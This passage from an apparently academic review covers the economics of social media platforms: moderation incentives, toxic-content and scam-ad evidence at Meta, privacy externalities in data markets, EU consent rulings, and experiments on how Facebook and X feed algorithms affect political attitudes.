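An advertising-funded platform earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many as possible. It lowers the cutoff only until the mildest users are just willing to stay. Users between 0.61 and 0.71 annoy milder users by more than they gain themselves, but they don't drive anyone away, so the platform keeps them.

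A subscription platform deletes the posts of some people who do more good than harm, because it can charge the remaining users a higher fee for a milder feed.

The advertising-funded platform can also delete too much. If α rises to 0.4, people with extreme views lose so much by being silenced that the social optimum is to delete nothing, but the platform still deletes everything above 0.71. Liu and colleagues also find that an advertising-funded platform may prefer a somewhat inaccurate classifier even if a perfect one is free. When users lose little from deletion, extreme users who sometimes escape it will stay on the platform and see advertisements.

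Neither model includes people outside the platform. If unsafe or extreme posts harm them, the socially optimal amount of removal is higher, and a platform that looks too strict in these tables might be about right.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

In Jiménez-Durán's first experiment, the people who became more active were the targets of hateful replies. Most people who see an abusive post are bystanders, who seem to react differently. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It hid anything that roughly three in ten readers would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which came to 7% of what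 these people would have seen.

Over the next six weeks, participants with filtered feeds spent 9% less time on Facebook than the comparison group, a difference of 1.3 minutes a day. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimate that the two companies lost $440 in revenue across all users. The participants with filtered feeds also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A company that cleans up its feed may therefore lose some business to competitors.

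Toxicity was also contagious. People who saw less of it wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Others who read those posts would benefit too, but the platform profits from this only if those readers become more active.

These results fit Jiménez-Durán's. A platform can gain by punishing someone who attacks a user and also by showing the quarrel to everybody else. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that a profit-seeking platform might do both.

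The experiment could not show how advertisers would respond if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone. Revenue might rise if they paid enough extra for a cleaner platform. The price of a thousand advertising views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk's takeover, but recovered to $2.23 in 2024. This suggests that advertisers' displeasure may not last, though it is weak evidence because many other things changed at Twitter in those years.

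Lower engagement does not necessarily mean that the participants were worse off. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There were some signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but no such difference for a post that only contained swearing. People may therefore click on hateful posts that they would rather not have seen.

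A platform that stopped personalising its feed could lose far more. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok and gave some of them randomly chosen posts in place of ranked ones. Their exposure to toxic posts, mainly hateful content about minorities, fell by 27%, but their use of the app fell by 35%, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

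Scammers pay platforms to run their ads, which gives platforms a financial reason to tolerate fraud. Fraudulent advertising should otherwise be a favourable case for the view that profit disciplines platforms, because its victims are mostly a platform's own users and honest advertisers dislike it too.

In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the documents, Meta projected late in 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the Reuters report and several that followed it.

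Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Under the earlier cutoff rule, R / (R + L), a 95% cutoff would minimise harm only if blocking an honest advertiser were 19 times as harmful as allowing a fraudulent one. Below the cutoff, Meta charged suspected scammers higher prices. This made it harder for them to win auctions for advertising space, but Meta also earned more from those who won.

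Meta also capped the revenue it would lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That cap included revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk. Staff noted that this sum almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

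Meta says the documents "present a selective view". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta reported that user complaints about scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million such advertisements in 2025. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertising from 10.1% to 5.8% by 2027.

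The documents support both sides. Meta responded to harm that threatened its business. In 2022 it told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers. Users had less influence. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

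A later Reuters report describes what happened when enforcement became expensive. In 2024, scams and other banned content brought in 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue, and a special team cut that share to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had also estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It chose to run these checks only where the law required them, as in Taiwan, where the threatened fines exceeded its local profits.

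Governments and victims have since tried to make these harms more expensive for Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025. In October, Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026) reported on that state's lawsuit, which alleges that Meta both profited from scam advertisements and helped create them. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in another case, Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Meta also invokes Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America disputes that the law goes that far.

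Victims who sue platforms may not succeed. Two financial professionals sued Meta because scammers had impersonated them in advertisements, and a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing the case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. But courts can impose enormous costs. Law360's *How A Cigar Box And An Expert On Lying Cost Meta $25B* describes a corporate deception trial in which lawyers won $25 billion from the company.

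### Where the two cases divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether the people harmed can reduce the platform's profit. The target of an abusive reply can spend less time on the app, and a brand can cancel its campaign. But someone who has lost their savings to a scam may still need Facebook to keep in touch with family, and people without an account have no usage to cut. The argument that omitted values fall to their minimum is strongest in these cases.

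The size of the harm matters too. If the abusive post in the first column of the dollar example cost outsiders $1 instead of $4, the company would be right to leave it up.

Often nobody knows whether the harm is closer to $4 or $1. A platform can measure lost engagement within days and lost advertising within months. Researchers needed a change in the law and records from many towns to estimate the effect on hate crimes. A company can easily neglect harms that are hard to measure, but a regulator would also struggle to estimate them accurately. If it put the harm at $4 when it was $1, it would order the removal of a post that should have stayed up.

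## Privacy: how one person's data exposes another

Refusing to hand over data only partly protects a person, because a platform can also learn about them from data about people they resemble. Friends tend to share political views, relatives share health risks, and colleagues often earn similar salaries.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which a platform buys data from people whose data reveal information about one another. In the model, the price of data can fall far below what users' privacy is worth to them, and in some cases people share so much that society would be better off without a market for data.

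### How the model measures a loss of privacy

Each user has a trait that the platform wants to know, such as how much they would pay for a holiday. Traits follow a bell curve and may be correlated across users. A user's data consist of the trait plus random noise.

Let the trait and the noise each have a variance of 1. Without data, the platform can only guess the average, and its expected squared error is 1. Leaked information, the reduction in that error, therefore runs from 0, when the platform has learned nothing about the user, to 1, when it knows the trait exactly. The payoffs are:

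Platform's payoff = leaked information about all users − payments to users

User's payoff = payment − v × leaked information about that user

The platform can give users money or a free service in exchange for their data. A user's value of privacy, v, is the user's loss per unit of leaked information, while the platform gains 1 per unit. Society therefore benefits when the platform learns about a user if v is below 1, and loses if v is above 1.

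The platform names a price, which the user can accept or refuse. A user who refuses still suffers from whatever other people's data reveal. The lowest price the user will accept therefore covers only the extra leak:

Lowest acceptable price = v × extra information leaked by the user's own data

If other people's data already leak an amount L about the user, the user's own data leak an extra (1 − L)² / (2 − L). This extra leakage falls from 0.5 when L is 0 towards zero as L approaches 1.

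### A sale that harms somebody else

In an example with two users, their traits have a correlation of 0.9. User 1 values privacy at 0.5 and user 2 values it at 3. If only user 1 shares data, 0.5 leaks about user 1 and 0.405 about user 2. If both share, 0.627 leaks about each, so user 2's data add only 0.222 to what the platform knows about user 2.

| Who sells? | Platform pays | Platform's profit | User 1 | User 2 | Society |
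|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 1 only | 0.25 | **0.655** | 0 | −1.215 | −0.56 |
| Both | 0.777 | 0.477 | −0.203 | −1.215 | −0.94 |

The platform does best by buying only user 1's data. It pays 0.25 for information worth 0.905 and earns 0.655. User 2 shares nothing, receives nothing and loses 1.215, so society loses 0.56.

In principle, user 2 could pay user 1 to keep the data private. An offer of 0.8 would leave both of them better off, and the platform could not afford to beat it. But user 2 would have to know whose data exposes them and make a deal with each of those people.

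Two people who both care about privacy can also harm each other. If each has a v of 2 and expects the other to sell, each will accept 0.444 for their data, because most of the damage will happen anyway. Both sell, and each ends up 0.81 worse off than if neither had. If each instead expected the other to refuse, neither would accept less than 1, and the platform would buy nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues make the strong assumption that the platform can bring about whichever outcome it prefers.

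The market can do more harm than good even when correlations are far below 0.9. Another example in the paper has two communities of ten users each, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same community. The first community values privacy at 0.9, so society gains only slightly when the platform learns about its members. If the correlation between the communities is 0.1, the paper's formula implies that the market does more harm than good once the second community values privacy at more than about 2.25. Each sale reveals very little about any one member of the second community, but the losses add up across ten sellers and the ten people they expose.

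The market works well if nobody's v is above 1. In that case, low prices only move money from users to the platform. The market also works well if the people who care most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's.

### Do people give data away because they don't care?

Most people let companies use their data for little or nothing in return. A common interpretation is that they do not care much about privacy, whatever they say in surveys. If so, v is low and there is little harm to correct.

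Another explanation comes from the model. The next table shows how the lowest price a user with a v of 3 would accept for their data changes as more of their contacts share theirs. Each pair of traits has a correlation of 0.9.

| Contacts who share | Leaked by contacts | Added by the user's own data | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.792 | 0.036 | 0.11 |
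| 99 | 0.889 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

The user values privacy equally in every row, but in the last row they will sell their data for the same price as someone who has no such contacts and values privacy at only 0.07. An economist could not tell the two apart from the price alone.

This weakens the objection but does not show that people care a lot, because both the externality and indifference would lead to low prices. The reply also holds only if users have some idea of how much others reveal. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this condition a little by letting users know only the likely range of correlations, but someone who had never thought about what others reveal would still ask for 1.50. If that person gives their data away for nothing, they may not care, or they may not have understood what they agreed to.

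To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell a random half of participants that their friends had already shared similar data, then ask all participants what price they would accept for their own. If the externality matters, the informed half should ask for less. Without this comparison, even a careful survey of what people would pay for privacy is hard to interpret.

### Why a rival platform may not help

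Competition often gets sellers a better price. In the model's competitive version, two platforms post prices and each user joins one of them. Users benefit from being on the same platform as other people. The model assumes that they lose privacy only to the platform they join. This assumption favours competition, because real platforms can also learn about people who never joined.

Suppose each of the original two users gains 1 from being on the same platform as the other. User 2 can escape the leak by moving to a rival, giving up 1 to avoid a loss of 1.215, for a net gain of 0.215. But user 1 also loses 1, and the first platform loses the 0.405 of information it had learned about user 2. If user 1 follows, the rival can buy user 1's data, which exposes user 2 again.

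Acemoglu and colleagues prove that competition can be worse for society than a monopoly. Suppose only people with a v below 1 have correlated traits. Society would do best if everybody joined one platform and these people sold their data. But each of them would prefer to leak less, so a rival platform can attract some of them by protecting them from the others' leaks. If the benefits of a large network are small and these users' concern for privacy is strong enough, users split between the platforms.

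Competition can also lead to a good outcome. When people benefit enough from being on the same platform, the threat that they will all leave at once can restrain it, although bad outcomes remain possible. A platform does not pay user 2 in either case for what it learns from user 1.

### What contacts reveal about someone who shares nothing

The size of the problem depends on how much a platform can learn from a person's contacts. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied this on Twitter in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They collected about 31 million public posts from 927 users and the 15 accounts that each user mentioned most often.

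They measured how often sequences of words in a user's posts had already appeared in earlier posts, either the user's own or their contacts'. More repetition means less uncertainty about the next word. From the amount of repetition, they estimated the highest success rate any algorithm could achieve at predicting that word, without training one themselves.

With a user's own earlier posts, the limit on prediction accuracy was about 53%, compared with 0.02% for a random guess from a typical vocabulary of 5,000 words. Posts from eight or nine contacts gave about the same limit as the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to a very large number of contacts and got a limit of 60.8%, which rose only to 64.0% when they added the user's own posts. They conclude that if someone deletes their account while their friends stay, the platform could still achieve about 95% of the accuracy possible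 with that person's posts included.

That figure exaggerates what friends in particular reveal, because much of what people write is ordinary English or a reaction to news that everybody is discussing. When the researchers replaced the contacts' posts with those of random users, or with random posts from the same hour, the limit was still 51.2%. Real contacts' posts therefore add 9.6 percentage points to that, and the user's own posts add another 3.2. By this stricter measure, contacts still supply about three-quarters of the information specific to the person, which is a lot if that person has shared nothing.

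Contacts who posted eight times a day were 23% less informative about the user than those who posted once a day, perhaps because they covered many topics unrelated to the user. Contacts who often mentioned the user were more informative.

Predicting words is also different from inferring a trait. To get from one to the other, Bagrow and colleagues suggest training a language model on the available posts and using it to estimate how likely the person would be to make various political statements. They did not test this, and their percentages are upper limits that a real system might not reach.

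The 927 users were also active on the platform. The researchers identified each user's contacts from the people the user had mentioned, and some of the contacts' posts would have been replies to the user. To build a profile of someone who never joined, known as a shadow profile, a platform would need to learn about the person's friendships elsewhere, for example from address books that friends upload.

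### Building privacy into a recommender

A company could subtract a penalty for leaked information from the formula that its recommender maximises:

Objective = predicted engagement − weight × total leaked information

The total should include people without accounts. To estimate it, the company would need a sample of people, with and without accounts, who agreed to reveal their true traits. It could then measure how much a given set of data improved its guesses about those traits.

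It would have to penalise the total leak, not just what each source adds to the others. In the two-user example, if both users share, user 1's data add 0.127 to what the platform would otherwise know about user 2, and user 2's own data add 0.222. These sum to 0.349, but the total leak about user 2 is 0.627. A company that checked its sources one at a time would miss nearly half of the leak, because each source adds relatively little once the company has the other.

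Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much one person's data can change the output of an algorithm. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible outputs A:

P(output is in A, using the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output is in A, using the second dataset)

A smaller ε gives more protection. One person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most 11% at ε = 0.1, but can multiply it by up to 2.7 at ε = 1.

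Algorithms meet this standard by adding randomness, which makes them less accurate. Suppose a platform samples 10,000 of a video's viewers to estimate what share of all its viewers liked it. If the true share is 10%, the typical error is 0.3 percentage points. If each viewer's phone reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which satisfies ε = 1, the platform can correct for the known rate of false reports, but its typical error rises to 1 percentage point. It would need about 11 times as many viewers to get back to 0.3. If the platform instead collects the true answers and adds noise only to the total, it loses hardly any accuracy, but it sees everyone's answers.

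Differential privacy does not remove the externality, because it limits what a person's *own* data reveal, and user 2 provided none. Adding noise to everybody's data hides user 2 a little, but the noise averages out across many contacts. If the variance of the noise in the price table rose from 1 to 4, the leakage from one contact would fall from 0.405 to 0.162, but the leakage from 99 contacts would fall only from 0.889 to 0.860.

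A company can also practise data minimisation, collecting and keeping only the data that a service needs. This can protect outsiders if the company gives up sources, such as address books, that reveal a lot about other people and do little to improve the feed. Deleting a small part of everything is less useful. When Bagrow and colleagues ignored the contacts' most recent 24 hours of posts, the predictability of the user's words fell by only about 0.9%.

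### Taxes and decorrelation

A government could tax each sale of data according to the harm it does to others. In the two-user example, the tax on user 1's sale would be 1.215. This is more than the platform's profit of 0.655, so the sale would not happen. But the right tax differs for each person, and to set it the government would need to know how much everybody values privacy and how closely their traits are related.

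A uniform tax is easier to administer but can block useful sales. A tax of 0.7 per sale would be enough to stop user 1 from selling data to the platform. It would also stop the sales of two users who both value privacy at 0.5, which would have been worth 0.627 to society.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a scheme called decorrelation. Everybody sends their data to a trusted mediator, who removes what each person's data reveal about others and then passes on the data of those who agree to sell. Mathematically, the mediator multiplies the list of everyone's data by the inverse of the matrix that records how their traits vary together. In the two-user example, the platform receives a multiple of:

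User 1's data − 0.9 × user 2's data

This number is uncorrelated with user 2's trait, so it reveals nothing about user 2.

When only user 1 sells in this example, the leak about user 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.018. Acemoglu and colleagues are therefore wrong here when they state that the platform still learns as much as before about anyone who sells, although they are right if everybody sells. No other transformation could keep the leak about user 1 at 0.5 while hiding user 2 completely, because only 19% of the variation in user 1's trait is independent of user 2's.

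The scheme still helps here, since society gains 0.009 instead of losing 0.56, but it protects user 2 by destroying nearly all the value of user 1's data. It works much better when people are less alike. With a correlation of 0.3, the leak about user 1 falls only to 0.414.

A practical difficulty is also that the mediator needs data from user 2, who wanted to share nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to trust the mediator. They suggest a rougher version that removes correlations between groups of users instead of individuals. They also suggest letting people decide whether a platform may use other people's data to target them.

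### Meta's pay-or-consent dispute

European privacy law gives people some control over their data by requiring companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Meta has argued with EU authorities for years about what this requires. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Meta first argued that it needed users' data to fulfil its contract with them. In December 2022, the Irish regulator ordered Meta to change its practice, and Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data instead. In October 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which represents national regulators, ordered a ban on using either justification for advertising based on people's behaviour.

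Meta then turned to consent, and from November 2023 users in the EU could either agree to personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription to see no advertisements. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest platforms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that such a platform must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse to let it combine their data.

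Meta had already added a free option with less personalised advertisements in November 2024. It later agreed to present that option more clearly from January 2026. The European Commission welcomed this and promised to gather evidence on how many people use the new option (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). In its compliance report, Meta (2026) maintains that the option goes well beyond what the law requires. Meta has appealed against the fine.

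The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) disagrees that Meta now complies. Its *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) objects that the first screen still offers only a choice between advertisements and a subscription, with the less personalised option appearing later. People who choose that option also have to sit through ad breaks, which are not made necessary by a lack of data. The screens describe the benefits of personalised advertising but not the tracking behind it. Meta says the choice is neutral and that users get equivalent access whatever they choose.

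On 9 December 2026, the General Court of the European Union upheld the 2023 ban. It found that Meta did not need personalised advertising to provide Facebook and Instagram, and had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail to serve its interests. Meta can appeal on points of law. The judgment does not settle whether Meta's current consent screens are lawful or whether the €200 million fine will stand.

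Even a perfectly fair consent screen would give people control only over their own data, and people without an account would never see it. In the two-user example, if user 1 accepts and user 2 refuses, the platform still learns 0.405 about user 2, or 65% of what it would learn if both accepted.

Data minimisation protects these people better, because it restricts what a company can collect from user 1 even if user 1 agrees. It is already a legal duty in the EU. BEUC notes that the EU's highest court has ruled against personalised advertising that uses people's data without limits on the amount, type or period covered. It wants regulators to investigate whether Meta complies.

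## Democracy: what experiments show about the political effects of feeds

Ranking could harm democracy by changing what people read and, through that, what they believe or do. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that it changes what people read. The evidence that it changes political beliefs is thinner and partly conflicting. Evidence about its effect on a whole country comes mostly from models and indirect comparisons.

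### Why rewarding likes and shares can favour extreme articles

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model a platform that ranks news articles by popularity. Each article gives an estimate of something unknown, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each reader starts with an estimate of their own. Both sets of estimates follow bell curves centred on the truth. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η:

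Popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

Readers mostly click on articles from their own side, and they click more on whatever is near the top. They share an article only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do this far more often. In one version of the model, readers at the exact centre never share anything. Readers one standard deviation from the centre share 39% of the articles they open that are close to their view, and readers two standard deviations out share 86%. (A standard deviation measures spread. About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.)

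Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 10 shares, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 30 shares. The extreme article ranks higher only if η is above 2. Once it is near the top, moderate readers click on it more often too, and their clicks help keep it there.

Raising η therefore increases engagement. It also increases the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on, which Germano and colleagues call misinformation, and widens the gap between what the two sides read. Personalisation, in which each side's clicks count more towards its own ranking, widens that gap further but has little effect on misinformation.

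The result reverses if everybody is equally likely to share. Most shares then come from the many readers near the truth, so a higher η ranks accurate articles higher. Germano and colleagues expect this for content such as film recommendations and service reviews. They cite data on 10 million Facebook users, whose shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes while their shares of sport and entertainment did not.

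The prediction about misinformation also depends on the truth lying close to the point that divides the two sides. When one side is mostly right, an article far from the middle may be more accurate than one near it, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change then.

### Testing the mechanism on people

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) checked these assumptions with 432 Americans. About half the participants on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would share or like an article they had opened. Among everyone else, the figure was between 30% and 40%.

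They then asked 1,534 people to choose from lists of ten articles about the same event, published by outlets from far left to far right. Each choice changed the ranking that later participants saw. Some participants saw a shared ranking that counted only clicks. Others saw a separate ranking for their own political group (left, centre or right), in which a click followed by a like or share counted as much as 101 ordinary clicks. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

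| Ranking | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Engagement, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the engagement ranking, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed.

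The experiment combined personalisation with a very large reward for likes and shares, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect. The experiment also had only three independent rankings per topic under each system, which is few when every click depends on earlier ones. It measured which articles people chose, but not what they thought afterwards.

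Platforms also display like counts, so popularity can affect clicks even without changing the order. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) randomised the positions and like counts of news articles. The top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The gap was larger for like counts, with 21% of clicks going to the article with the most likes and 7.2% to the one with the fewest.

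### Facebook's change of formula in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to passive reading. In the model, this amounts to raising η. Germano and colleagues looked for political effects in Italian opinion polls. They compared people who used the internet to form their political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change.

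The share of people who described themselves as left or right, rather than centre, centre-left or centre-right, rose by 4.6 percentage points more among internet users than among others. That share averaged 36% beforehand. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, also rose more among internet users. Germano and colleagues report a difference of 0.9 standard deviations in their text, but the figures in their table work out to about 0.12.

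In the United States, the share of Facebook users calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative" rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more after the change than the share among users of other social media.

These comparisons have the advantage of covering a change that reached everybody at once. But people were not randomly assigned to use Facebook, and the Italian polls included no question about Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the increase in extremism became clear around the third month after Facebook's change. When Germano and colleagues left out January to March, their estimates grew, which makes the campaign itself a less likely cause. The election's aftermath could still have affected internet users differently from people who follow politics on television.

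### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed with the ten most recent from accounts the person followed, and asked the person about each tweet.

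The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in the anger authors expressed, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

Users did not seem to want the political tweets that the algorithm selected. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them, they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. They rated ranked tweets overall 0.06 standard deviations higher, so the mismatch between the ranking and their stated preferences was specific to politics.

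One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want, which Milli and colleagues simulated by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Such a feed could therefore satisfy every user without helping the people targeted by the hostility. However, the simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

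*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, suggests how the mismatch arises. It studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, using a language model to score posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and comparing the scores with users' own values. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

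Replies may be part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't, perhaps because they were arguing. Since X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, arguing with a post could bring more posts like it. The evidence for this is slim, because participants liked, reposted or replied only 961 times in the day that Epstein and colleagues tracked them, and 6.8% of those actions were replies.

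### The Meta experiments of 2020

Audits show what a ranking promotes, but not whether it changes anyone's politics. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to test this on Facebook and Instagram.

In one experiment, researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Germano and colleagues' summary, ranked feeds led to more engagement, more posts from like-minded sources and fewer from moderate ones. But switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes over the three months of the study. A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People spent less time on Facebook and clicked on partisan news less often, but again there was no detectable change in their attitudes.

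A third experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by about one-third for 23,377 Facebook users. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, these users saw more content from the other political side and saw uncivil language less often. Their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

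Taken alone, these experiments suggest that feed algorithms change what people read without changing what they think.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who already used the platform's ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of giving the ranked feed to people who had not been using it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

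Before the experiment, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had not been using it and off for the other 3,759. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Bold results are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

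| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

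A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. This null result is fairly informative because the group was larger, and the reported figures rule out a move of more than about 0.03 standard deviations back in the liberal direction.

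Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists, and some users began to follow them. Of the users who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. In a smaller sample, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm than for people who had not. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

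This is a reason not to conclude from the null result of Meta's chronological-feed experiment that Facebook's algorithm had no political effect. Someone who discovered a commentator through the algorithm in 2018 would still have seen that commentator's posts in a chronological feed in 2020. If the algorithm had already changed people's opinions, switching it off for three months might have left the opinions and their source in place. But this doesn't show that the algorithm had an effect, because nobody ran the switch-on experiment on Facebook. The explanation also fits the like-minded-sources experiment less well, because researchers in that experiment directly reduced how much people saw from sources they agreed with.

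The asymmetry on X could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They are a minority, and they tend to be older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

The experiment also compared two whole feeds, so it cannot separate the effect of ranking by engagement from that of anything else in X's code, including its owner's preferences. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

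The main concern for democratic quality is that a company's default setting could move opinions on a war and a criminal investigation without users knowing. A shift towards conservative or liberal opinions is not in itself a loss, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad. The algorithm also reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%, which bears directly on how well people can inform themselves.

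### What trials on individuals leave out

An experiment that changes some people's feeds compares them with others in the same country at the same time. The measured difference between the two groups excludes anything that affects both equally.

Suppose ranked feeds reward angry posts, so politicians and journalists write angrier ones, and everybody's hostility towards the other party rises by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Reading a ranked feed adds another point. An experiment that moved some people to a chronological feed would find an effect of only 1 point, because both groups would still be exposed to the angrier politicians and journalists. Abolishing ranked feeds might reduce hostility by 6 points. The effect on society could also be smaller than in the experiment, for instance if parties changed their message to win back the voters they were losing.

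Some evidence suggests that what people see in their feeds affects what they write. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones themselves. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit would understate the algorithm's influence if Twitter's users had already learned to write what it rewards, because the chronological feed used for comparison would contain those tweets too.

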